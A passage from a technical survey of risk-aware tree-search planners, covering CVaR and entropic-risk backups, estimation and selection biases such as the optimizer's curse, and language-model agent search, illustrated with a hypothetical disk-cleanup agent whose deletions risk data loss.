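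Their basic planner, CVaR-MCTS, has a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_s$ at each decision point, as in the planners with local prices on expected harm. With a single type of harm, it selects the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+\beta_R\,b-\lambda_s\Big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}(s,a)+\beta_C\,b-B_s\Big),\qquad b=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated reward, $\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ is the CVaR estimated from simulated runs, $B_s$ is the remaining budget, and $N$ is the number of visits. The constants $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ scale the two exploration terms.

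These terms have opposite signs and together add $(\beta_R-\lambda_s\beta_C)\,b$ to an action's score. The proofs set both $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ to $\sqrt2$, so the total is negative when the multiplier $\lambda_s$ exceeds 1. The search then favours actions it has already tried, even though this is when finding a safer one matters most.

The budget update has a more serious problem. After each run, the planner applies

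$$\lambda_s\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_s+\eta\,(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}-B_s)\big),\qquad B_s\leftarrow B_s-\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}(s,a)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Zhang and colleagues describe $B_s$ as the allowance left after the harm so far, but the formula deducts the estimated harm still to come. Suppose the limit is 20 and the disk agent's deletion has a CVaR of 14, comfortably within it. After one run the budget is 6, and after two it is −8, although nothing has been lost. The multiplier then keeps rising and penalises an action that meets the limit. Even if a builder applies the deduction only once, when passing the budget to the next decision point, it counts the same future harm twice.

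Deducting only the harm already done, as the text describes, still wouldn't enforce the stated limit. Learning that the directory is in use does no harm, so the budget would be 20 in both branches. A local check would accept the plan to abort, which has branch CVaRs of 10 and 20, even though its whole-run CVaR of 27.2 breaks the limit. It would reject the plan to finish, which has a branch CVaR of 50, even though its whole-run CVaR of 14 is within the limit. To enforce the limit, a planner needs the threshold and accumulated harm from the exact method.

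### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem says how many visits each internal point of the tree needs before its CVaR estimate is reliable. With the tail fraction written as $\alpha$ and $\beta_C=\sqrt2$, the requirement is

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{4\,\ln(2K/\delta)}{\alpha^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of constraints, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For the worst 5% of outcomes, an error of 0.1, 95% confidence and one constraint, this is about 590,000 visits per point. For the worst 1%, it is nearly 15 million. By comparison, T-UCT completed about 1,000 runs per decision on the large grids described earlier, and those runs were spread over the whole tree.

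The proof also measures harm as an average per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.1 in that average is therefore an error of 2 in the total over a 20-step plan. Reducing the error in the total to 0.1 would take 400 times as many visits, about 236 million. The proof then sets the number of samples equal to the planning horizon, so its last line restricts the number of steps in a plan rather than the number of visits. It also assumes that the estimated CVaR is already within the limit, so it doesn't show that the search will find a plan that complies.

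According to another theorem, the multipliers converge to their best values, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. But the last inequality in its proof only limits how much the squared error can grow at each update, which isn't enough to show that the error shrinks.

A third result is that the regret after $T$ runs is at most a multiple of $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. Regret is the total reward lost compared with the best plan within the limit. A planner that breaks the limit can get more reward than that plan, so low regret is not evidence that a planner is safe.

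Wasserstein-MCTS, or W-MCTS, adds a margin to the CVaR estimate to allow for errors in a learned model. The margin is $\varepsilon_0/(\alpha\sqrt{N(s)})$, where $\varepsilon_0$ reflects the initial model error. It is the largest increase in CVaR that an uncertainty set of radius $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt{N(s)}$ allows under the Wasserstein distance, on a harm scale from 0 to 1. The corresponding safety guarantee holds with probability at least

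$$1-\frac{2}{T^2}-2e^{-2\varepsilon_0^2}$$

If $\varepsilon_0$ is below 0.59, this is negative and guarantees nothing. A confidence of 95% requires an $\varepsilon_0$ of about 1.36. For the worst 5% of outcomes, the margin after 1,000 visits is then 0.86, so almost any action would exceed a strict limit. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 74,000 visits.

The margin depends on how often the search has visited the decision point, not on how often it has tried each action. All actions at a point therefore get the same margin, which cancels when the search compares them. The margin can affect the choice only by changing the multiplier, and it doesn't steer the search away from actions it has rarely tried.

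### What the traffic tests show

Zhang and colleagues first tested the planners on a grid with hazardous cells. Both brought the CVaR at 10% below the limit within 2,000 episodes, while ordinary MCTS never did. They then used four simulated traffic tasks with 20-step plans, and ran each planner 30 times. These are the highway results:

| Planner | Reward | CVaR at 10% | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
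| Ordinary MCTS | 0.414 | 0.695 | 0.573 |
| C-MCTS | 0.535 | 0.563 | 0.448 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.298 | 0.221 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.236 | 0.148 |

The new planners had the best results in all four tasks, but it is unclear whether they met the limit. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.2 per step, or 4 over 20 steps. If the table gives harm per step, both planners exceeded the limit in all four tasks. If it gives totals, even ordinary MCTS was far below the limit, and the constraint made no difference.

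Reward and mean harm also add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 for every planner in every task, so the safest planner was always the most rewarding one. These tests can't show how a planner behaves when being safer means giving up reward, which is the reason to have a limit on CVaR.

### Entropic risk

The entropic risk measure from the previous section describes the whole run and still has an exact step-by-step backup. Its caution parameter, $\lambda$ in that section, is $\beta$ here, to keep it apart from the Lagrange multiplier. Santos and colleagues use the recursion

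$$V_h(s)=\min_a\ \frac{1}{\beta_h}\ln\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\beta_h\,[\,c(s,a)+\gamma V_{h+1}(s')\,]},\qquad \beta_h=\beta\gamma^h$$

where $h$ is the number of steps from the start and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The logarithm at one step undoes the exponential at the step before, so nothing gets lost on the way up the tree.

Without discounting, the disk agent never changes its mind:

| $\beta$ | Judged from the start: finish, abort | On finding the directory in use: finish, abort | Choice both times |
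|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4, 3.7 | 8.2, 20 | Finish |
| 0.05 | 22.4, 18.3 | 42.5, 20 | Abort |

With discounting, $\beta_h$ shrinks as the run goes on. An agent that replans has to continue from the reduced value. If it starts again from the original $\beta$, it becomes more cautious than it planned to be and may abandon the plan.

The planner of Santos and colleagues, ERM-MCTS, replaces the average harm of each action with

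$$\frac{1}{\beta_h}\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\beta_h x_i}\Big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the total harms of the runs that took the action, measured from that point on. The published version stores every $x_i$, but a running average of the exponentials is enough, so the planner needs hardly more memory than ordinary MCTS.

Santos and colleagues use an exploration bonus proportional to $\sqrt{\sqrt{N(s)}/N(s,a)}$ instead of the logarithmic term in UCT. They report that later researchers found a flaw in Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis of UCT, which assumed independence that doesn't hold inside a search tree. They prove that, with this bonus, the root estimate converges to the best attainable entropic risk and the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

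High caution makes the bound much weaker. For a single decision, the bound contains the factor $e^{2\beta R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible harm. With $R=100$, as in the disk example, the factor is about 7 at $\beta=0.01$ and 22,000 at $\beta=0.05$.

The planner does better in practice than the bound suggests. In one test, a simulated robot packed groceries and could crush or spill them, with total harm scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With 5,000 runs per search, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 25 cut the number of accidents in 500 episodes from 40 to 7. The factor in the bound is about $5\times10^{21}$ at $\beta=25$, which makes the bound too loose to be useful here. The planner of Hayes and colleagues, adapted to entropic risk, had 40 accidents at $\beta=1$ and 5 at $\beta=25$, so the exact recursion showed no practical advantage over tracking accumulated harm.

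What a designer gives up is a limit with a plain meaning. "The worst tenth of runs should average no more than 20" has no direct translation into a value of $\beta$. Entropic risk does provide an upper bound on CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\ \le\ \frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta C}\big]+\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\beta}$$

Minimizing the right-hand side over $\beta$ gives the entropic value-at-risk, which Hau and colleagues also study. For immediate deletion with a 10% tail, it is about 68, while the CVaR is 14. A planner that relied on this bound would reject many plans that meet the limit.

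Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, applied ERM-MCTS to goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state, and found that caution can have drawbacks. In one task, an agent had to explore a grid evenly but could get stuck on difficult ground. Raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1,000 lowered the worst cost in 128 runs from 0.93 to 0.48, but raised the average from 0.167 to 0.30. In another task, an agent had to collect two resources, and the more valuable one was close to enemies. At $\beta=8$ the enemies never defeated the agent, but in 82% of runs it returned with only the less valuable resource or with nothing.

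## How sampling and selection distort risk estimates

Most of the disk agent's figures so far come from exact probabilities. A planner that simulates futures has only estimates, and the backup carries their errors up the tree. Random errors partly cancel at chance points but not at decision points, because there the planner prefers whichever action looks least harmful. An action can look harmless just because the search never simulated its bad outcomes.

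### Harm that is missing from the tree

A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run has a 61% chance of not appearing in a search of 500 runs. If its harm is 10,000, the expected harm is 10 per run, but the average over the 500 runs is 0 with probability 61%, 20 with probability 30%, and 40 or more with probability 9%. The estimate is unbiased because it averages 10 over many searches, but the agent acts on only one search, which will probably show no harm. If the planner divides the 500 runs equally among ten actions, each action gets 50 runs, and the chance of missing a disaster this rare in a given action rises to 95%.

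Some planners use the same samples for every action. *DESPOT* (2016) describes a planner for agents that can't observe the full state. The planner draws a set of random scenarios in advance and builds a tree with every action but only the observations that occur in those scenarios, which keeps the tree small. If a rare disaster could happen whatever the agent does and none of the scenarios includes it, the disaster is missing under every action, so comparing the actions doesn't reveal it.

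A search also counts any harm beyond its last step as zero, unless the leaf estimate includes it. Suppose one plan has a 3% chance of failing at once and no risk afterwards, while another has a 0.5% chance of failing at each of 20 steps. A five-step search without leaf estimates puts the second plan's failure probability at 2.5% and chooses it, although the true figure is 9.5%. This error always favours plans that postpone harm, and more runs don't reduce it because they all stop at the same depth.

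How much a missed harm matters at the root depends on the backup. If the disk agent's planner simulates deletion 200 times, there is a 37% chance that no run both finds the directory in use and loses data. Suppose this happens and every other estimate is exact:

| Rule | True value | With the loss missing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Failure probability | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Whole-run CVaR at 10% | 14 | 9 |
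| Nested CVaR at 10% | 50 | 10 |
| Worst case | 100 | 100 |

The deletion now passes a 1% limit on failure. The worst case is unchanged only because the search also found a loss in the unused branch. Nested CVaR changes most, and it is just as sensitive in the other direction. About 20 of the 200 runs reach the in-use branch. The nested score is 10 if those runs include no loss (36% of the time), 50 if they include one (38%) and 100 if they include more than one (26%). Each of these losses changes whole-run CVaR by only 5.

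### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten actions each fail 2% of the time, and the planner tries each in 100 independent runs. There is a 76% chance that at least one action shows no failures. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 0.25%, an eighth of the true rate. As with the best-case backup, the error comes from picking the lowest estimate.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and estimates that have a standard error of 1, the best estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. When they are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original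 paper reported this average as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*.

The same holds when a planner minimises harm. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the lowest estimate can't exceed the lowest of the averages. More data makes the error smaller, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the probability of being too optimistic doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

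In a tree, the planner may select at every decision point. If every action has a true expected harm of 20 and every leaf estimate has a standard error of 10, a decision point that backs up the lowest of ten estimates has an average value of about 4.6. A chance point above it that averages five such values removes some of the noise but none of the bias. When the next decision point again takes the lowest of ten, the result averages about 0.6. Visit-weighted averages avoid this accumulation, but they overstate harm by including actions that the search tried only to explore. There is no reason for this upward error to cancel the downward error from selection.

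Lucky sampling distorts the comparison between actions more under the worst-case rule than under averaging. Suppose a failure has a harm of 100 and one action happens to have no failures in its samples. Averaging the sampled outcomes gives that action an advantage of about 2 over the others. Backing up the worst sampled outcome gives it an advantage of 100 over any action with at least one sampled failure.

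A limit on failure probability does not protect against this error if the planner applies it to the raw estimate. With a limit of 1%, none of the ten actions is acceptable. But an action passes if it fails at most once in 100 runs, and at least one of the ten passes 99.4% of the time. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) identifies the same weakness in rules that compare an estimated mean cost with a budget. Planners that use a Lagrange multiplier have a related problem, because an underestimate of harm also lowers the penalty.

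CVaR estimates can be too low even before any selection. The exact CVaR at 1% for deletion is 100. With 100 runs, the worst 1% is a single run. That run has no loss 24% of the time, so the estimate averages only 76.

The bias reverses when an imagined adversary picks the outcome or the model, because the adversary picks whatever looks most harmful and so favours overestimates of risk. The two biases alternate in a minimax tree, and in some games this makes deeper search produce worse play.

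### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Deeper search normally helps, and it was a main reason the chess computer Deep Blue succeeded. In the early 1980s, though, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial board games in which deeper minimax search led to worse moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews this work and extends it to UCT.

In the early games, whether a final position was a win was independent of whether its neighbours were wins. In later models, correlation between neighbouring positions was enough to remove the effect. In 2010 Nau and colleagues reconciled the competing explanations. They found that the effect is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, when nearby positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation function can return only a few distinct scores. It isn't widespread in real games, but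 they found it in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

Nguyen and Ramanujan built games in which every position is a win for one side. The winning side always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of its other moves loses with a probability they call the critical rate. They generated 500 games for each setting and compared the quality of UCT's first move after 10 runs and after up to 100,000. At a critical rate of 1, more search made the choice worse whatever the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a strong preference for exploring. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. High critical rates are common in chess, where about 40–50% of the positions they sampled had a rate above 0.9.

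The cause is the average backup. If UCT explores evenly, the value of a move approaches the share of winning positions far below it. With $b$ moves per position and a critical rate of $\gamma$, each further move shrinks the difference in this share between a winning and a losing first move by a factor of

$$k=1-\gamma\Big(1-\frac1b\Big)$$

With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the difference halves at every move and is only 0.1 percentage points after ten moves. At a critical rate of 0.5, it is still 5.6 points. The moves therefore become indistinguishable even if UCT evaluates every position perfectly. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens when the exploration constant is large enough. For 1,000 runs, the proof requires a constant of about 8,500, far above any normal setting, but they observed the effect in experiments at much lower values.

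The finding applies only partly to irreversible harm. In these games the opponent's next blunder can undo a player's blunder, so the averages converge, but nothing later in the tree restores a deleted file. A closer match is a procedure in which only one action in ten is safe at each step. An average backup includes every run that tried one of the other nine, and a deeper tree contains more of these runs.

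### More search with an imperfect evaluator

The clearest recent measurements come from language models that search for solutions to mathematics problems. At each step the model proposes several continuations, and an evaluator's scores determine which partial solutions are kept. The problems have known answers, so researchers can check whether the search chose correctly. These studies measure accuracy rather than harm, but selection works on the scores the same way in both cases.

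Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how many candidates a search can usefully compare. They assume one correct candidate that is better than the others by $\Delta$, and scores with a standard error of $\sigma$. The best of the wrong candidates gets a bonus from selection of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, which exceeds $\Delta$ once the number of candidates $n$ is above

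$$\hat n=1+\exp\Big(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

If $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, the limit is 2.6 candidates. Running four times as many simulations per candidate halves $\sigma$ and raises the limit to 8.4, and running nine times as many raises it to 91. Making scores more accurate therefore helps much more than adding candidates.

The experiment tested three models on 5,975 questions. One evaluator was perplexity, a measure of how predictable a model's text is to that model. With this evaluator, keeping four partial solutions during the search instead of one lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and didn't change it for Qwen. With a trained evaluator of reasoning steps, the same change raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. The gains are more convincing than the losses, because Llama's 5.4-point drop is only about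 one and a half standard errors.

The formula alone also can't explain a loss. If all the scores are equally noisy, the correct candidate is still the most likely to score highest, so selection does no worse than picking at random. It does worse only if the evaluator systematically scores wrong candidates higher or if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose nine familiar actions each fail 1% of the time and have had 1,000 runs, while a tenth fails 5% of the time and has had 20 runs. The tenth has a 36% chance of showing no failures, in which case it almost always looks safest. A random choice would pick it 10% of the time. Learned evaluators have this problem with unfamiliar states. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021), which analyses why tree search can weaken an agent with a learned value function, notes that the estimates vary more for states outside those the agent normally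 visits.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided search with sampling whole solutions. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct solution under guided search minus the share under sampling, in percentage points.

| Difficulty | One solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
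| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with no such problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The measure favours variety because one correct solution out of 32 is enough. An agent has to choose a single action, so the right-hand column overstates what it would lose. Two other results are closer to an agent's situation. In 77–89% of failed searches, the evaluator had discarded a promising partial solution. When Yu and colleagues kept eight partial solutions but generated more candidates to choose from, results didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

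Evaluators are also less reliable far from the outcome. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a correlation of about 0.5 between the evaluator's score and correctness near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Over 23 sets of problems, MCTS was 71.2% accurate. Generating eight complete solutions and picking the one with the best final score was 72.7% accurate and took less computation. At least one of the eight was correct 79.8% of the time, so the evaluator sometimes picked a wrong solution when a correct one was available.

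Errors compound when the search permanently discards branches. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves that the chance of having a viable partial solution left is at most the product of the chances of surviving each step. If each step has a 5% chance of discarding the last viable branch, the chance of losing it within 20 steps is 64%.

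Their remedy is to penalize similarity among the partial solutions the planner keeps, because similar ones probably share the same scoring error. This improved results by 17–35% on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings. The penalty can keep branches from being pruned during the search, but it can't correct the final choice of action, because every candidate gets the same penalty when the planner keeps only one.

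*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) instead lets the search backtrack, which requires computation that grows with the square of the solution's length. This also works only inside the search, since an agent can't undo a real deletion. Scoring each partial solution several times helps a little. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), going from one evaluation to three raised accuracy by 2–6 points. Repetition averages out random error but doesn't remove the evaluator's bias.

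### Remedies and their costs

The simplest correction is to judge an action by an upper confidence bound on its harm. After 100 runs without a failure, as with the disk agent's 100 deletions, the 95% bound is almost 3%. If the planner chooses among ten such actions and the bounds must all hold together, each bound rises to 5.2%. These bounds should be exact bounds for counts. An action with no observed failures has a sample standard deviation of zero, so the usual margin of two standard errors would also be zero.

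To show that each of ten actions is below a 1% limit, the planner needs 528 runs without a failure for each, or 5,280 in total. This test will also reject good actions, since one with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 41% chance of failing at least once in 528 runs. The planner should apply the upper bound when making its final choice, not in the selection stage of the search, where it would steer runs away from the rarely tried actions that most need them.

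Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the risk the planner would have expected before sampling the action. Suppose experience suggests a failure rate of 2%, and the planner gives this the same weight as 100 runs. An action with no failures in 100 runs then gets an estimate of 1% instead of 0%, while one that fails in 30 of 100 runs gets 16% instead of 30%. The adjustment helps offset lucky samples, but it also makes exceptionally dangerous actions look safer.

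#### Carrying uncertainty up the tree

A planner can also back up the uncertainty in its estimates. *Monte-Carlo tree search with uncertainty propagation via optimal transport* (Dam, Stenger and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that stores a mean and a standard deviation at each node. At a decision node, it combines the actions' means, and separately their standard deviations, using a visit-weighted power mean. For each action, it averages the standard deviations of the successor nodes and applies the discount. It then explores by adding a bonus proportional to the standard deviation, or by Thompson sampling. The planner is called Wasserstein MCTS, but it is unrelated to the one that adds a margin to CVaR.

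Averaging standard deviations with a power of 1 is equivalent to assuming that the errors are perfectly correlated. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average overstates the uncertainty. The assumption is reasonable when one learned model supplies every leaf estimate, because its errors are probably related.

The standard deviation measures uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of possible harms, and it shrinks toward zero as runs accumulate. After enough runs, the disk agent's deletion would have a mean harm of 1.4 and a standard deviation near 0, and neither number would show that the deletion could cause a harm of 100. The method helps with noisy estimates but not with missing ones, because a branch that the search hasn't sampled adds nothing to either number.

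The tests measured only reward. In a maze game with hidden ghosts, the version with Thompson sampling scored 77.7 after 65,536 runs per decision, against 28.5 for UCT and 72.2 for D2NG, an earlier Bayesian planner. After 1,024 runs, D2NG led 71.6 to 67.4. The Thompson sampling version explores better, but there is no evidence yet on whether it makes harm estimates safer.

#### Simulating rare harm more often

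Importance sampling makes a rare outcome more common in the simulator and gives it less weight in the average. If an outcome $x$ has a true probability $p(x)$ and the simulator produces it with probability $q(x)$, then

$$\mathbb E_p[C]=\mathbb E_q\Big[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x)\Big]$$

Suppose the simulator raises the probability of the one-in-1,000 disaster to one in ten and multiplies its harm by 0.01. The disaster then appears about 50 times in 500 runs, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 55,000 ordinary runs.

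The builder has to know which outcomes to make more common, and the simulator has to provide their true probabilities. The weights multiply over the steps of a plan, so if the simulator changes the odds by a factor of two at each of 20 steps, the weights of complete runs can differ by a factor of a million or more, and a few runs may determine the whole estimate. The backup must also use the weights instead of raw visit counts, or the planner would overstate this disaster's probability a hundredfold.

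*iX-BSP* (2021) describes IS-DESPOT, a version of the DESPOT planner that draws its scenarios in this way. The designers have to calculate the sampling distribution offline for each problem, which is a serious limitation for an agent that meets new situations.

When a disaster develops in stages, importance splitting can estimate its probability without changing any of the simulator's probabilities. It simulates up to an intermediate stage, restarts from the runs that reached it, and multiplies the fractions of runs that reach each stage. A one in 1,000 loss might require a directory in use, then an outdated backup, then a failed recovery, each with a probability of 10%. With 100 runs per stage, the standard error is about half the true value, compared with almost twice the true value for 300 ordinary runs. *ARES* (2016) adapts the method to build plans and describes plain sampling as intractable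 for such events. Splitting needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state and a builder who can name the stages. Neither method finds a harm that the simulator leaves out.

#### Learning to predict harm in advance

A safety critic is a model that learns to predict harm before the agent has to act. In C-MCTS, the critic is a group of networks. To get useful training data, Parthasarathy and colleagues vary the penalty on harm so that the simulated agent is sometimes reckless and sometimes careful, and many runs end near the limit. Each network learns from the next step's prediction instead of the total harm over a whole run, which makes its estimates less noisy.

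This moves most of the computation offline. On a 7-by-7 Rocksample grid with eight rocks, C-MCTS earned 11.0 with about 1,000 runs per decision, while CC-POMCP earned 9.8 with about a million. The critic can also correct a crude planning model. In a grid with unsafe cells, wind in some places pushed the agent down with probability 0.3. The planner's model had no wind, but the critic was trained in a simulator that had wind with probability 0.25. C-MCTS avoided the windy route and never entered an unsafe cell, while CC-POMCP took that route and did enter unsafe cells.

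Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that training removes dangerous errors over time. If the critic underestimates the harm of a branch, the simulated agent takes it, suffers the harm and adds it to the training data. If the critic overestimates the harm, the agent avoids the branch, which is safe but may lose reward. The optimizer's curse therefore helps during training, because selection leads the agent to the underestimates that need correcting. But retraining a network on new data can create underestimates elsewhere, and the correction works only for harms that occur in the training simulator. When that simulator overstated the accuracy of a sensor by up to 32.5%, the agent broke its limit more often than when the error was at most 11.7%. Critics trained on short-horizon plans also led to violations.

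### Testing a planner's risk estimates

After the planner chooses an action, an assessor can start by re-estimating that action's harm from new simulations, using new random numbers and ignoring the results stored in the tree. Selection can't bias these runs because they played no part in the choice. After the first action, the simulated agent should keep replanning as it would in use, because the limit normally applies to its actual behaviour rather than the plan at the root.

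To support a failure limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the assessor needs 299 runs without a failure:

$$0.99^{299}\approx0.0495$$

The test requires 473 runs if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 runs without a failure. The assessor should fix the number of runs and permitted failures beforehand, because extending the test after a failure until the result looks good reintroduces selection, as does testing one action after another until one passes. If ten actions all have a true failure rate of exactly 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 299 runs without a failure.

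This test is hard to pass. An action with a true failure rate of 0.5% is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A failed test therefore doesn't show that an action is unsafe, and the assessor may need a larger test that permits some failures.

An assessor can compare predicted with realised harm over many decisions. Suppose a planner makes 1,000 separate choices with an average predicted failure probability of 0.5%, and 14 of them end in failure. If the predictions were accurate, about five would fail, and the chance of 14 or more failures would be below one in 1,000. To find the cause, the assessor can repeat the comparison for actions picked at random from the same trees. If the predictions are accurate for random actions but too low for chosen ones, selection is the problem. If they are too low for both, the leaf estimates or the search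 depth are more likely causes. Running both comparisons in a more accurate simulator, or checking them against records of real use, can reveal errors in the planning model that runs in the planner's own simulator would repeat. For a planner that uses nested CVaR, the assessor should compare expected harm or failure probability rather than the nested score, which doesn't predict the average of any set of runs.

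The last test is to vary depth and search effort. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the amount of search before deploying a planner. For a safety assessment, the plot should show predicted and realised harm, for example at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs per decision and at several depths.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Predicted harm falls as the planner compares more actions, but realised harm doesn't | Selection of underestimates |
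| Predicted harm jumps when the search goes one step deeper | Harm just beyond the old depth, which the leaf estimate missed |
| Realised harm rises with search effort | Lookahead pathology, or an evaluator that underrates some dangerous actions |

In these comparisons, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate with reasonable reliability takes about 2,300 complete episodes at each setting. If running that many is impractical, the builder can add an artificial disaster of known probability to the simulator and check how often the planner's estimate includes it.

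## Tree search by language-model agents that act on real systems

Most of the planners described so far can run a simulator thousands of times without consequences. A language-model agent, which is a language model with tools such as a web browser or a command line, often has no simulator. The simplest agents take one action at a time. The model reads the current page, writes out some reasoning, acts and reads the result. ReAct, a common design of this kind, takes each action without first exploring where the alternatives would lead.

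A tree planner built from such an agent asks a language model for several candidate actions at each point. The environment, or a model of it, returns the result of each candidate. A language model, often the same one, scores the results, and a search rule picks the next point to explore. The choice of backup matters here as it did before, but there is the added difficulty that getting a result from a real environment means performing the action.

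### What the search stores and backs up

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted MCTS to language-model agents. Their planner, LATS, usually samples five actions at each point and performs all five. It gives each result a starting value, which combines the model's own rating of the run so far with a bonus for actions that the model proposed repeatedly. It then plays a run to the end, gets a reward $r$ from the environment, and updates every point on the path:

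$$V(s)\leftarrow\frac{(N(s)-1)\,V(s)+r}{N(s)}$$

This is the ordinary average backup. In the pseudocode, the count $N(s)$ starts at 1, so the model's rating counts as the first result. A second version of the formula takes the old value and count from the previous point on the path, which looks like a misprint. After a failed run, the model writes an analysis of its mistakes and reads it before later attempts.

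In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, LATS with the language model GPT-3.5 bought an item that met every requirement in 38% of 50 tasks, compared with 28% for ReAct and 32% for the best of 30 ReAct runs. Removing the model's ratings cut LATS's accuracy from 63% to 37% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia pages.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) uses best-first search, which always continues from the most promising state found so far. A model takes the task, the screenshots and the earlier actions as input and rates the current state as a success (1), a failure on the way to success (0.5) or any other failure (0). The state's score is the average of 20 ratings. The planner never passes a score back to an earlier state. When the search stops, the agent goes to the highest-scoring state.

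Tree search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on copies of popular websites, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the related benchmark WebArena. On a subset of 200 tasks, the agent solved 24.5% without search, 28.5% with one rating per state and 37.0% with 20 ratings per state. It solved 43.5% when the search used the benchmark's own success signal instead of the ratings.

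The planner WebOperator (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) scores an action before performing it. A model first writes a checklist of subgoals, then estimates the probability that the action completes each one and the probability that it makes partial progress. The score is the first probability plus half the second, averaged over the checklist. WebOperator also uses best-first search and does not back scores up the tree. If the model proposes the same action twice, the planner adds the scores, so an action proposed twice at 0.4 outranks one proposed once at 0.5.

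GATS, by Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, searches in a world model instead of the real environment. For each action, it looks for a written rule that states the effect. If there is no rule, it uses the most frequent effect in its logs, and if it has too few logs, it asks a language model. The value of an action's result is

$$v=p\,\frac{10}{d+1}-u\,(1-p)$$

where $d$ is the predicted number of steps left to the goal, $p$ is the planner's confidence in the prediction, and $u$ is a penalty for uncertainty. The first term is 0 if the goal is out of reach. GATS averages these values for each action and takes the action with the highest average.

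| Planner | Number it stores | How it combines numbers | Where harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS | Reward at the end of a run | Running average up the path | Nowhere |
| Koh and colleagues | Average of 20 ratings of a state | Picks the highest-scoring state | Nowhere |
| WebOperator | Predicted progress of one action | Picks by score and type of action | A "destructive" label, with no amount |
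| GATS | Closeness to the goal, less a penalty for uncertainty | Average for each action | Nowhere |

More recent planners appear to follow the same pattern. *SYMPHONY* (2026) describes a search that stores the average return of each state, and *GLIDE* (2026) describes one that estimates a state's value from the cumulative reward of a simulated run. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) defines the value of a partial solution as how promising it is for reaching a correct answer.

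### How a progress score hides a rare disaster

Suppose the disk agent's judge checks only whether the disk has enough free space. Deletion then scores 1 whether or not someone needed the data, so the 1.4% chance of loss doesn't affect the score.

If a stricter judge counted lost data as a failed task, deletion would score 0.986 on average. Suppose the agent could archive the directory instead, but 3% of the time the archive is full, so the directory stays where it is and the task is unfinished. Archiving would score 0.97, so the planner would choose deletion. Because an unfinished task already scores 0, the lowest possible score, the judge can't penalize destroying the only copy of something more heavily, however valuable the data.

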